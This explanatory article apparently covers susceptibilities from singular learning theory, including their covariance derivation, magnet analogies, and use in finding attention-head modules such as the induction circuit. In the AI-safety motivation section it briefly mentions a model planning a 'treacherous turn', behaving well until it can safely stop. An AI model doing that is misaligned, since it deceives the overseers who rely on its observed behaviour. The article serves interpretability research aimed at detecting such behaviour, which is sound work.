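# Susceptibilities: what a neural network's response to changed training data shows about its internal structure

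## Background: trained networks, their loss, and descriptions between the whole and the circuit

A susceptibility measures how much some property of a trained neural network would change if its training data changed slightly. Researchers compute it without retraining the network, by randomly varying the weights around their trained values and recording which quantities rise and fall together. Since 2025 they have collected these measurements into tables, with a row for each kind of data and a column for each part of the network, and searched the tables for parts that belong together. The method comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, and most of its users have worked at Timaeus, a research organisation that applies the theory to AI safety.

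### Loss, attention heads and the induction circuit

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, its weights, which together form one long vector w. A language model is a network that takes a context x, a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and assigns a probability p(y | x, w) to each token y that could come next. Training adjusts w so that the tokens that really do come next in the training text receive high probability. The loss measures how far the model falls short of this:

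L_n(w) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y_i | x_i, w)

The loss on a sample of n examples is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one would have a loss of zero. The population loss L(w) is the same average taken over the whole data distribution. Training stops at some weights w*.

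Most current language models are transformers. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) describes a transformer as keeping one vector for each position in the text, which every layer adds to. A layer contains several attention heads and usually one multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head spreads its attention over the current and earlier positions and adds a transformed version of the information there. An MLP works on each position separately. The heads and MLPs communicate through the running sum of their outputs, called the residual stream. Pythia-1B, an openly released model with about a billion weights, has 16 layers, each with eight heads and one MLP, for a total of 144 parts.

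The first susceptibility experiments, reported by Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Structural Inference*, used a much smaller network, a transformer with two layers of eight heads each, no MLPs, about 3 million weights and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. In the paper's notation, 1:6 is head 6 of layer 1, counting from zero. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, had already sorted the network's heads into named types by behaviour. Previous-token heads attend to the previous token, current-token heads attend to the current token, and induction heads continue repeated sequences. The remaining heads are called multigram heads because removing them mostly harms the prediction of multigrams, which are common token sequences that may have gaps.

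The induction heads are part of the standard example of a circuit, a set of parts whose joint computation researchers can follow step by step. Suppose a story introduces a character with an unusual two-token name, u followed by v. When u appears again, v is a good guess for the next token, even if the pair never occurred in the training data. Two layers of attention are enough to make that guess. In layer 0, a previous-token head writes information at each position about the token before it, so the position of v contains information about u. In layer 1, an induction head at the second u attends to that position and raises the probability of v. In the small transformer, the induction heads are 1:6 and 1:7, and they rely on the previous-token heads 0:1 and 0:4 and the current-token head 0:5. Baker and colleagues count a repetition as an induction pattern only if v follows u at most 5% of the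 time in general, because otherwise a model could predict v from the frequency of the pair alone. Since other methods had already established this circuit, it is a test case for any new way of finding structure.

### Many weights, one function

Different weights can produce exactly the same predictions. In a toy model with two weights u and v and a loss of (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, so the best weights form a line instead of a point. Statisticians call a model regular if every change of weights changes the predictions and no direction is flat to second order. All other models are singular, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) explains that neural networks are prime examples. Half the number of weights is a sensible measure of complexity for a regular model, but it can be far too high for a singular one,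 because many of the weights, or combinations of them, don't affect the predictions.

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces the count with a quantity that depends on the shape of the loss. The weights near w* whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than a small tolerance ε fill a volume V(ε). As ε goes to zero, V(ε) shrinks like ε^λ, up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC). A regular model with d weights has λ = d/2, so the bowl w₁² + w₂² has an LLC of 1. The toy loss (u + v)² also has two weights, but its LLC is 1/2 because the data constrain only their sum. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is flatter still, with an LLC of 1/4. Lau and colleagues interpret λ as the number of additional bits needed to specify suitable weights each time an already small tolerance is halved. A low LLC means that many nearby settings do equally well, and the solution is simple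 in this sense.

Nobody can measure such a volume directly in a space of millions of dimensions. The practical route goes through a probability distribution over the weights near w*, the local posterior:

p(w) ∝ exp{ −nβ L_n(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖² }

Weights with a lower loss are more probable, and so are weights closer to w*. The product nβ, where n is the sample size and β is an inverse temperature, sets how sharply probability falls as the loss rises. The number γ sets how strongly the distribution favours weights near w*. Without that preference, random draws could move along the flat directions to a different solution.

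Suppose the loss rises as ½μs² along some direction, where s is the distance from w* and μ is the curvature. The local posterior along that direction is then a normal distribution with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). Baker and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 300 in their main experiments. At those values, a direction with curvature 100 has a standard deviation of about 0.017. A completely flat direction has a standard deviation of about 0.058, which depends only on γ because μ is zero.

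The LLC estimate is nβ times the average rise in loss under this distribution:

λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) )

If random displacements barely raise the loss, the estimate is small. For a loss that is bowl-shaped in every direction, Ji and colleagues calculate the average exactly as ½ Σ nβμ_i / (nβμ_i + γ), with one term for each direction, where μ_i is the curvature in that direction. A direction whose curvature is large compared with γ/nβ adds nearly one half and a flat one adds nothing, so the estimate is close to half the number of directions that the data constrain. Directions with intermediate curvature add less than one half. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, for example, a direction of curvature 10 adds only one quarter, although the data do constrain it. The estimate therefore depends on the choice of nβ and γ as well as on the network.

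Lau and colleagues found that LLC estimates were accurate in deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights, where theory supplies the true values. They also trained an image classifier, ResNet18, with various learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were associated with a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images, even though training loss fell to zero in most of the runs. For transformers there are no true values to compare with, and Wang and colleagues rely more on the order of the estimates than on their size. Ji and colleagues raise a more serious objection. In Pythia-1B, standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical magnitude and changed the model's predictions. When the pull back toward the trained weights was strong enough to preserve the predictions, the result reflected almost nothing but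 that pull. The objection also matters for susceptibilities, since they are averages over the same kind of distribution.

### Between one number and a wiring diagram

The loss and the LLC each describe a whole network with one number. These numbers are easy to track through training and to compare between similar models. But while a rise in the LLC may mean that new structure has appeared, it doesn't show which heads contain that structure or what text it concerns. The LLC also doesn't measure how much a constraint matters. Ji and colleagues give the example of a single weight that scales a model's output. The LLC is 1/2 whether setting that weight to zero would ruin the prediction or barely change it.

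The other end of the range is the circuit, traced step by step, which is the usual goal of mechanistic interpretability. In a good example from the same paper, Ji and colleagues gave Pythia-1B strings of nested brackets and asked which parts produce the correct closing bracket. They set the output of each of the 144 parts to zero in turn (ablation), then restored parts to an ablated model until most of its preference for the right bracket came back. They used further tests to assign roles to 26 parts in five stages, from encoding the tokens, through keeping a record of the open brackets, to shaping the final prediction. One result is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism. Deleting the directions that carry the record of open brackets cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while deleting equally many random directions left it at around 60%.

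It is also evidence about one task in one model, and each new task requires much of the same work again. The outcome can depend on what replaces a deleted output, and redundancy can hide a part's role. Ablating any one of the eight heads in Pythia-1B's layer 0 had a modest effect on the brackets, but ablating all eight did far more damage than the sum of the separate effects. Redundancy has a similar effect in the function f = a + b − ab when a and b both equal 1. Setting either one to zero leaves f at 1, so someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters, but setting both to zero reduces f to 0.

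Susceptibilities describe a network at a level in between, as groups of parts that act together. Researchers hope to find which heads form a group, and on which patterns in the data, without choosing a task beforehand. In its review of its 2024 work, Timaeus calls this approach "top-down", in contrast to the bottom-up work of tracing mechanisms, and describes its tools as a sequence of increasing resolution that starts from the LLC of the whole model. This level leaves out the computation. One could learn that five heads respond together to repeated sequences without learning that one of them marks each position with the token before it. The groups also depend on how the researcher first divided the network into parts. If a single head does two unrelated jobs, a table with one column per head will not separate them.

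"Module" here means a group of components that respond alike to some data patterns and differently from the other components, where a component is a subset of the weights chosen in advance, usually one attention head. A module in a machine also has a boundary and can be removed and replaced, but similar responses do not guarantee either property. Two heads might respond alike because one feeds the other, because they duplicate each other's function, or because both depend on something earlier in the network. Baker and colleagues apply the phrase "functional modules" to the induction heads and the multigram heads, which ablations had already shown to differ in function. In a network whose internal structure nobody has studied, a module in this sense is a hypothesis about function, and testing it requires an intervention.

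### Origins and aims of the research

Watanabe defined the learning coefficient in 2001 and set out the general theory in his 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. For years it was used mainly to choose between statistical models. Daniel Murfet, then a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, proposed a research programme to apply it to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Lau and colleagues, including Murfet, published their estimator in August 2023, and Timaeus began work that October with four people and $145,000. A year later, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC for single heads and for particular kinds of data.

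In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, a 2024 podcast interview by Filan, Hoogland, the director of Timaeus, described an effort, then just starting, to hold the weights fixed, change the data, and observe how the geometry of the loss around those weights responds. Baker and colleagues gave the idea its present form in April 2025, in a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They defined a susceptibility as the rate at which the local posterior's average of a chosen quantity changes when the data distribution shifts, and they reported that they identified the induction circuit from a table of these rates. In a follow-up, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Gordon, Baker and colleagues regard the method's usefulness as established, but only for "very small language models".

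Much of that circle has since moved to Resolution, a nonprofit first named Sequent, which Murfet, Hoogland and others from Timaeus launched in June 2026 with alignment researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A month later, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving promised it $160 million (Pirate Wires, *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment*, 2026). The base grant is $108 million, and the rest depends on hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The money supports several lines of work, of which singular learning theory is one. Less work comes from outside the circle, so the study by Ji and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, is particularly valuable as a check on the underlying geometry.

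The theory is of interest for AI safety because a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting, a gap described in *Learning Theory*, a page of UK AISI's research agenda. Two networks may reach the same loss by different internal means, which affect what each will do on unfamiliar inputs. Hoogland told Filan that a better theory might show when a test result predicts behaviour after release, and might even someday let researchers detect that a model is planning a "treacherous turn", in which it behaves well until it can safely stop. Timaeus adds that developers align today's models largely by selecting training data, so an account of how patterns in data become structure in the network would let them choose the data with more foresight. Resolution's founding statement is more guarded, suggesting that the theory might show developers when to intervene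 in training to influence a model's behaviour most effectively, but not what that behaviour should be.

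## How a response to changed data becomes a covariance

Suppose developers have trained a language model on a mixture of web text and want to know how slightly more legal text would have changed it. They could retrain with the extra text and compare the two networks, but training is expensive, and two runs can also differ for unrelated reasons, such as their random starting weights. A susceptibility measures something narrower and doesn't require a second run. It is the rate at which an average over the local posterior changes as the data begin to shift.

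### The definition and its derivation

Let q be the training distribution and q′ the probe distribution, the data towards which it shifts. A number h between 0 and 1 sets the size of the shift:

q_h = (1 − h) q + h q′

At h = 0.01, one example in a hundred comes from the legal text and the rest come from the original mixture. The population loss is an average over the data, so it mixes in the same proportions. If L′ is the loss on the probe distribution, then

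L^h(w) = (1 − h) L(w) + h L′(w) = L(w) + h ΔL(w), where ΔL(w) = L′(w) − L(w)

The next choice is an observable φ, which can be any quantity computed from the weights. Baker and colleagues mostly use the component loss, the rise in loss when only one component's weights vary. Write ⟨φ⟩_h for the average of φ under the local posterior built from L^h. The susceptibility is

χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩_h/dh, evaluated at h = 0

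The derivative turns out to be a covariance. Baker and colleagues prove this for neural networks, and Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, a primer on the theory, set out the same steps. Let π(w) = exp{−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²} be the factor that favours weights near the trained ones. It doesn't depend on the data. The average of φ is then a ratio of two integrals, ⟨φ⟩_h = N(h)/Z(h), with

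N(h) = ∫ φ(w) exp{−nβ L^h(w)} π(w) dw

Z(h) = ∫ exp{−nβ L^h(w)} π(w) dw

Only the exponent depends on h, and differentiating the exponential brings down a factor of −nβ ΔL(w). At h = 0 this gives

N′(0)/Z(0) = −nβ ⟨φ ΔL⟩ and Z′(0)/Z(0) = −nβ ⟨ΔL⟩

where angle brackets without a subscript are averages under the original posterior. By the quotient rule, the derivative of N/Z is N′/Z − (N/Z)(Z′/Z), so

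d⟨φ⟩_h/dh = −nβ ( ⟨φ ΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩ )

The bracket is the covariance of φ and ΔL, which is positive if the two tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing by nβ leaves

χ = −Cov[φ, ΔL]

Shifting the data by h multiplies the probability of each setting of the weights by a factor proportional to exp{−nβ h ΔL(w)}. Settings that do comparatively well on the legal text become more probable, and the others less probable. If the settings that become more probable tend to have a high φ, the average of φ rises.

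The right-hand side of the identity does not involve the shifted posterior, so researchers can estimate it from random draws of weights around w*, without retraining. They can reuse these draws for another probe distribution by evaluating the loss of the same weights on its data. The argument requires only that the loss be an average of losses on single examples, so it also applies outside language modeling. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies it to reward models, which are networks that score answers according to human preferences.

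The result applies only to weights near w*. It does not predict where a new training run would end, since a run on the shifted data could reach a different solution.

### A check with one weight

A network with a single weight w is small enough to check by hand. Let the loss be L = w², which has its minimum at w* = 0. Let the data shift add ΔL = 0.5w to the loss, let the observable be the weight itself, φ = w, and set nβ = 30. We leave out the pull towards w* for now, so γ = 0.

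The posterior is proportional to exp(−30w²), so it is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/60. The covariance of w with 0.5w is half that variance, 1/120, so χ = −1/120, or about −0.00833.

We can also calculate the response directly by finding the new minimum. The shifted loss is w² + 0.5hw, which equals (w + 0.25h)² minus a constant, so its minimum and the posterior mean both lie at −0.25h. The mean moves by −0.25 per unit of h, and dividing by 30 gives −0.00833, the same result as the covariance calculation, which didn't require finding the new minimum.

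Restoring the pull towards w* changes the size of the response, but the identity still holds. With γ = 300, the value Baker and colleagues used, the variance falls from 1/60 to 1/360 and χ shrinks to −0.00139. A flatter loss makes the response larger. If γ were zero again and the loss were 0.1w², the variance and χ would both be ten times their original size. Weights can move a long way in a flat direction with little increase in loss, so a small change in the data has a large effect there.

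The influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1974, is an older statistical formula for how a minimum moves. For one weight, it multiplies the slope of φ by the slope of ΔL, divides by the curvature of L and reverses the sign. In the example this gives −(1 × 0.5)/2 = −0.25, the rate found above. With many weights, the curvature is a matrix, and dividing by it means inverting it. Elliott and Murfet show that nβχ agrees with this formula in regular models when nβ is large. In a singular model, such as the toy loss (u + v)², the matrix has no inverse, but the covariance is still well defined. This is the main reason to prefer the covariance for neural networks.

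### From single tokens to any shift in the data

Legal text is a coarse probe, because it differs from ordinary text in vocabulary, punctuation and much else. The finest probe is a single next token y in a single context x. Write ℓ_xy(w) = −log p(y | x, w) for the loss on that token. The per-token susceptibility is

χ_xy = −Cov[φ, ℓ_xy − L]

The susceptibility for a token measures the network's response to giving that token slightly more weight in the data. *Towards Spectroscopy* takes its title from an analogy with spectroscopy in physics, which is used to infer a material's internal structure from its response to small disturbances.

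Two facts follow from the subtraction of L. The average of ℓ_xy over the training distribution q is L, so the average of ℓ_xy − L is zero, and per-token susceptibilities average to zero over q. Over a probe distribution q′, the average of ℓ_xy is L′, so the average of ℓ_xy − L is ΔL. Covariances respect averages, and hence

χ = average of χ_xy over q′

Suppose the training data contained only two kinds of token, one making up 80% of the text with a susceptibility of −1 and the other making up 20% with a susceptibility of +4. Weighted by these shares, the susceptibilities average to zero, as they must. Data containing equal amounts of each would have a susceptibility of ½(−1) + ½(4) = 1.5. The response to any other mixture can be calculated from the per-token values in the same way, without choosing the probe distributions in advance. The values are relative because more weight on one token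 means less on all the others, so a negative value means that φ falls compared with its response to typical text.

Baker and colleagues tested the averaging rule in their two-layer transformer. For every attention head and dataset, they compared the mean of the per-token values with a susceptibility estimated from the whole dataset. The whole-dataset estimates mixed in only 10% of the probe data, so the per-token means should have been ten times larger. The best-fitting line had a slope of 9.794, and the correlation was 0.958. This is good evidence that the two estimates are consistent, but both are covariances under a local posterior, so the comparison doesn't test whether a retrained network would respond as predicted.

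Statisticians knew this identity long before anyone applied it to attention heads. Elliott and Murfet credit it to Paul Gustafson's 1996 paper on the local sensitivity of posterior expectations. If example i in a dataset has weight ρ_i, the derivative of the posterior average of an observable φ with respect to ρ_i is −β times the covariance of φ with the loss on that example. Gustafson also studied changes to the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. In 2018, Ryan Giordano, Tamara Broderick and Michael Jordan used such derivatives to correct variational Bayes, a fast approximation that tends to understate uncertainty. Giordano and Broderick, and separately Yukito Iba, later used posterior covariances to estimate how much a Bayesian answer would vary if one collected the data again. When φ is the loss on another example, the derivative is called the Bayesian influence function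 in recent work on neural networks. Baker and colleagues extended this work by tying the observable to a part of the model and allowing any shift in the data.

Gustafson's version is exact for a given dataset. The version with the population loss L is an idealisation because nobody knows the full data distribution, so in practice researchers use the loss L_n on a sample instead. Elliott and Murfet justify this substitution in a companion paper, *Linear Response Estimators for Singular Statistical Models* (2026), by proving that the difference between the sample and population versions vanishes as β goes to zero and nβ goes to infinity. The theorem covers singular models, but it assumes exact draws from the posterior. It therefore doesn't account for the error from approximate methods such as stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), the noisy form of gradient descent that researchers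 use to draw the weights.

### Walls in a magnet

Physicists call this identity the fluctuation–dissipation theorem and use it to study materials whose particles they cannot inspect one by one. The energy H corresponds to the loss, and an external field corresponds to the shift in the data. At inverse temperature β, a configuration has probability proportional to exp(−βH), so low-energy configurations are more probable, as low-loss weights are in the local posterior. If a field of strength h changes the energy to H − hF, the average of φ changes with h at the rate β Cov[φ, F]. The formula has no minus sign because hF is subtracted from the energy, whereas hΔL is added to the loss.

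Elliott and Murfet illustrate the method with the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each site on a square grid holds a spin of +1 or −1, and the energy is lower when neighbouring spins agree. The spins are almost independent at high temperature, and nearly all of them align at low temperature. Correlations extend across the whole grid at the critical point between these two regimes, where the inverse temperature β is about 0.4407.

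Elliott and Murfet's first experiment uses a 20×20 grid with a wall down the middle. The wall is a column of sites with no spins, except for one active site that forms a gap. The left and right edges of the grid also join, so there is a second, longer path between the halves. They chose one spin in the left half as the probe and tested whether the covariances alone can show which half it belongs to. At each temperature, they drew 20,000 configurations and computed the covariance of the probe with the total spin of each half.

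At β below about 0.2, both covariances were small because the spins hardly affected one another. At β between 0.3 and 0.4, the left half responded strongly and the right half hardly at all, and the ratio of the two covariances peaked above 25. Near the critical point, correlations passed through the gap, both covariances became large, and the ratio fell towards 1. The wall was the same at every β, but a physicist would report two nearly separate halves after measuring only at β = 0.35 and might miss the division after measuring only at the critical point.

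In the simulation, both covariances collapsed above the critical point. Elliott and Murfet attribute this to their sampling method, which got stuck with the spins mostly up or mostly down. The true equilibrium includes both arrangements and has large covariances. By design, the pull towards w* restricts a neural network's local posterior in a similar way, so its covariances omit differences between solutions.

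In the second experiment, the edges no longer join, and a horizontal wall divides only the right side of the grid. This creates three regions: A, the whole left side, B at the top right and C at the bottom right. A is open to both B and C, but B and C touch only through A. Elliott and Murfet placed two probes in each region and computed the covariance of each probe with the total spin of each region at β = 0.44. The result is a response matrix with six rows and three columns:

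| Probe | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, upper half | 25 to 41 | about 15 | about 3 |
| A, lower half | 25 to 41 | about 4 | about 13 |
| B, both probes | 11 to 16 | 25 to 41 | 0 to 1 |
| C, both probes | 11 to 16 | 0 to 1 | 25 to 41 |

Every probe has its largest covariance with its own region. The near-zero entries show that a wall separates B and C, and the moderate entries in the first column show that A connects them. The two probes in A also have different covariances, because the upper one is near B and the lower one is near C. In a neural network, the regions correspond to parts such as attention heads, and the probes correspond to tokens.

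The analogy supports the hope that a table of covariances can reveal internal divisions, but Elliott and Murfet already knew where the walls were and drew the regions to match. The matrix correctly assigned the probes to those regions, but it was not used to find the boundaries. Researchers also choose the components of a network in advance, so the same caution applies there.

The other reservation is that how modular a system looks depends on the temperature as well as on the walls. In the second experiment, close to the critical point, a probe's covariance with its own region, B, was only about two or three times its covariance with A. The ratio was 25 at the best temperature in the first experiment, although the grids differ and the numbers are not strictly comparable. The researcher chooses the corresponding settings for a network, nβ and γ, so a response matrix computed at one setting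 can show sharper groups than a matrix computed at another. A grid of spins can't show how strong this effect is in a transformer, but the effect is a good reason to repeat the measurement at several settings.

### Changing the temperature instead of the data

A related study leaves the data alone and varies the temperature itself. Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, considers posteriors in which the probability of the data under the model is raised to a power β. At β near 0 the data hardly count, and at β = 1 the result is the ordinary Bayesian posterior. For each model, Plummer chose a quantity m that summarises its structure and plotted

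χ(β) = β Var(m)

where Var(m) is the variance of m under the posterior.

The first model was a mixture of two bell curves centred at +μ and −μ, with m = |μ|. The second was reduced-rank regression, which predicts several outputs through a matrix of limited rank. Here m was the matrix's second singular value, which is zero if the matrix has rank one. The third was a neural network with ten hidden units, trained to imitate another network. Plummer defined the strength s_j of each unit as the product of the sizes of its incoming and outgoing weights, and used the effective number of active units, (Σ s_j)² / Σ s_j². This number is 10 if all ten units are equally strong and 1 if only one is active.

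In all three models, χ(β) peaked near the temperature where the structure changed. In the regression, the second singular value fell towards zero as β rose. In the network, redundant units became inactive, and χ(β) peaked where the posterior contained solutions with different numbers of active units. These results are consistent with the magnet example, since the same model and data can appear to have more or fewer working parts at different temperatures.

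Plummer's χ(β) = β Var(m) is the response of m to a hypothetical field that acts on it directly. The rate at which m changes with temperature is instead the covariance of m with the logarithm of the data's probability, as Plummer proves by the same quotient-rule argument as before. A large variance allows m to change rapidly with temperature but does not guarantee it, because m could fluctuate widely in ways unrelated to how well the model fits.

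The neural network result has another weakness. Plummer wants observables that depend only on a model's predictions, so that redundant weights do not affect them, but the effective number of units also depends on how the weights produce those predictions. Replacing one active unit with two identical units, each with half the outgoing weight, raises the effective number from 1 to 2 without changing the predictions. The peak may therefore partly reflect different ways to write the same function. Plummer presents the experiments as illustrative, and they use models small enough to sample at many temperatures.

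### Limits of a first-order measure

A susceptibility is a slope at h = 0, so it can be zero even when the eventual change is large. This happens in the example of the single weight with loss w² if the observable is φ = w². The covariance of w² with 0.5w is zero because the posterior is symmetric around zero, so χ = 0. But the average of w² is 1/60 + h²/16, which at h = 1 is almost five times its value at h = 0.

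The derivation also holds at other values of h if we take the covariance under the posterior for that mixture. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) uses a covariance formula of this kind for mixtures between the two distributions. In the example, the formula gives χ(h) = h/240, which correctly shows the response growing as the data shift. However, each mixture requires a new round of sampling, whereas the slope at h = 0 requires only one.

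The units of h are also arbitrary. If one researcher defines h = 1 as a complete switch to legal text and another defines it as a 10% admixture, the first will report susceptibilities ten times as large. Baker and colleagues therefore warn against comparing magnitudes across probe distributions. A larger response to computer code than to legal text may only mean that code is further from the training data. Changing the scale for one probe distribution multiplies its whole row of the response matrix by the same number, which preserves signs and ratios within the row. We can therefore still say that one head responds twice as strongly as another to the same shift.

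Baker and colleagues used a mixture with only 10% probe data because the trained weights may no longer be near a minimum of the loss if the data change completely. This mixture makes ΔL exactly one tenth as large at every setting of the weights, so the covariance is also one tenth as large. Apart from sampling error, the pattern of responses is the same as for a complete change. The first-order prediction is more plausible for the smaller change, but using it adds no information about what would happen after a larger one.

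## What is measured in each part of the network, and what it says about the loss

The choice of observable determines what a column of the response matrix describes. Baker and colleagues chose the component loss because it is specific to one attention head but still reflects how well the whole network predicts.

### Freezing the rest of the network

Split the weights into two groups, w = (u, v), where v contains the weights of a component C and u contains all the others. Their trained values are u* and v*. The component loss is

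φ_C(w) = δ(u − u*) [L(w) − L(w*)]

The bracket is the rise in population loss above its trained value. The factor δ(u − u*) is a Dirac delta, which is zero unless u equals u* and has a total integral of one. An integral containing this factor includes only settings in which every weight outside the component keeps its trained value. For head 1:6 of the small transformer, only the weights of 1:6 vary, and the rest of the network, including the other 15 heads, stays fixed.

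A delta is not an ordinary function. Nobody can evaluate φ_C at a random draw of all the weights, because u would almost never equal u* exactly. Elliott and Murfet show that its posterior average splits into two factors:

⟨φ_C⟩ = (Z_C / Z) · ⟨L(u*, v) − L(w*)⟩_C

The subscript C marks an average under the component's own local posterior, in which only v varies. Z_C and Z are the normalising integrals of the component's posterior and the full posterior. Researchers don't compute the ratio Z_C/Z. It multiplies all of a component's susceptibilities by the same positive number, so it doesn't change their signs, and standardising the columns of the response matrix removes it.

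The delta also has a less obvious effect. Write K for the rise in loss L(u*, v) − L(w*). Without the ratio, the susceptibility of the component is

χ_C = −( ⟨K ΔL⟩_C − ⟨K⟩_C ⟨ΔL⟩ )

The last average has no subscript because all the weights vary in it. The expression is therefore not quite a covariance within the component, and rearranging it gives

χ_C = −Cov_C[K, ΔL] + ⟨K⟩_C ( ⟨ΔL⟩ − ⟨ΔL⟩_C )

The second part depends on how randomly varying all the network's weights changes the loss on the data in question. If this raises the loss on one token far more than on most others, that token receives a positive contribution in every column, in proportion to ⟨K⟩_C. Two heads can therefore have similar columns partly because they share this baseline, even if their weights have unrelated functions.

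### The complexity of a single head

Multiplying ⟨K⟩_C by nβ gives the refined LLC of the component, which is the LLC estimate with all other weights frozen. Wang and colleagues, who introduced this quantity, also allowed a second refinement that replaces the training data with another distribution q′ in both the posterior and the loss.

They estimated refined LLCs for all 16 heads at checkpoints throughout training, which gave one curve per head. They then grouped similar curves with the K-means algorithm, using no information about what any head does. The groups matched the head types.

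The head types came mainly from a separate procedure. Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average, found the 1,000 token predictions that worsened most, and compared them with templates such as repeated sequences and closing brackets. Head 1:5, for instance, is a bracket specialist, and 98% of its most affected predictions fit a bracket template. In layer 1, heads with low refined LLCs tended to follow simple rules such as closing brackets, while heads with high values had memorised many different multigrams.

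Changing the data distribution revealed finer differences. At the end of training, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost identical refined LLCs on the training text, but 1:6 had a clearly higher value on code. Ablating 1:6 did the most harm to predictions on repeated sequences containing punctuation and special characters, which fits with 1:6 specialising in code. The curves for code also indicated that 1:7 formed several thousand training steps before 1:6, and ablations supported this.

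Wang and colleagues also used text generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only fairly simple multigrams. Partway through training, the multigram heads in layer 0 lost complexity on this text relative to the ordinary training text. The researchers inferred that these heads were shifting from predicting simple sequences to passing information to layer 1. To test this, they disrupted only the connection from those heads into head 1:5. The disruption raised the loss on nested brackets from about the predicted stage of training onward. At the end of training, it had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

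This last result is the strongest, because an intervention confirmed the connection that the refined LLCs had suggested. The match between curves and head types is weaker evidence for singular learning theory in particular, because Wang and colleagues could also separate the groups of heads with a much older measure, the sum of the curvatures of the loss. They say they could not have grouped the heads confidently from the final values alone, so the method needs checkpoints from throughout training. It also needs new sampling for every dataset, because the posterior depends on the data.

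A susceptibility needs only one checkpoint and replaces the comparison between two datasets with a slope. Baker and colleagues connect the two by writing the rate of change of the refined LLC as

[ λ̂_C(q_h) − λ̂_C(q) ] / ( (nβ)² h )

The susceptibility differs from this because its observable remains the loss on the original data while the posterior shifts. The two would be equal if the observable changed along with the data. Baker and colleagues accordingly call the susceptibility "a kind of" rate of change, and a calculation below shows that the difference can be large.

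### Support and suppression

Baker and colleagues also interpret the sign of a head's standardised susceptibility for a single next token y in a context x. They take a negative value to mean that the head supports the continuation y, and a positive value to mean that the head suppresses it.

If random changes to a head's weights that raise the overall loss also tend to make y less probable, the trained head probably helps to predict y. The overall loss and the loss on y rise together, so their covariance is positive, and the minus sign in the formula makes the susceptibility negative. If the changes that raise the overall loss tend to make y more probable instead, the trained head was presumably making y less probable.

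A head's susceptibility to the same token can be positive in one context and negative in another. In scientific papers, the susceptibility of head 0:0 to the token "to" is typically positive in ordinary sentences and negative inside LaTeX commands, which are used to typeset mathematics. In text from a technology forum, the susceptibility of head 1:7 to a slash is positive in web addresses and negative between alternatives.

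A positive susceptibility can mean active opposition to a token or only below-average support for it, and the sign alone cannot distinguish them. Suppose a single weight w has loss L = w², with nβ = 30 and no pull towards the trained value. A token whose own loss is 1.5w² has ℓ_xy − L = 0.5w² and a susceptibility of −1/3600, or about −0.00028, which counts as support. A token whose loss is 0.5w² has a susceptibility of +0.00028, which counts as suppression. But moving the weight away from its trained value harms both predictions, and the second is only harmed less than average. Standardisation doesn't help, because it also measures each token against the mean.

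Baker and colleagues tested whether the sign of a head's susceptibility matches the head's direct effect on the output. The network's final matrix converts the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying that matrix by the head's output matrix shows how much each of the head's internal coordinates, or neurons, would directly raise or lower each token's score. If negative susceptibilities reflected direct support, tokens with more negative average susceptibilities should tend to have higher direct effects. Baker and colleagues rejected this hypothesis because the fitted slopes were tiny and inconsistent in sign across the 16 heads, and the fits explained very little of the variance.

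The test was crude. It averaged each token's susceptibility over all contexts, although the slash shows that opposite signs can cancel. It also averaged over all neurons, whether or not they were active, and left out the effects that layer 0 heads have through layer 1. The result rules out simply equating the sign of a susceptibility with a head's direct effect on a token, but the head could still support the token indirectly.

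For heads 0:0 and 1:2, on code and on mathematics problems, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the rise in its loss after they set the head's output to zero. They reasonably present this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. But it is also evidence against the idea that susceptibilities show which tokens a head supports, because deleting the head should do the most harm to those tokens. Ablation is a much larger change than a small variation of the weights, and other heads may compensate for it, which could explain part of the mismatch.

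Some indirect evidence does suggest that the layer 1 multigram heads suppress repetition. Their average susceptibilities rise with context length, most clearly beyond about ten tokens, and longer contexts contain more repeated sequences. But Baker and colleagues don't think suppression fully explains the trend.

### What the response depends on in a regular model

The shape of the loss near w* determines the size of a susceptibility. The simplest case is a regular model, with an isolated minimum and a positive curvature μ_i in every direction i. As nβ grows, the posterior narrows around w*, and the Laplace expansion approximates its averages by a series in powers of 1/nβ. The coefficients depend only on derivatives at w*. Ignoring the pull towards w*, Elliott and Murfet obtain

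χ ≈ −(1/nβ) Σ_i (∂_i φ)(∂_i ΔL) / μ_i

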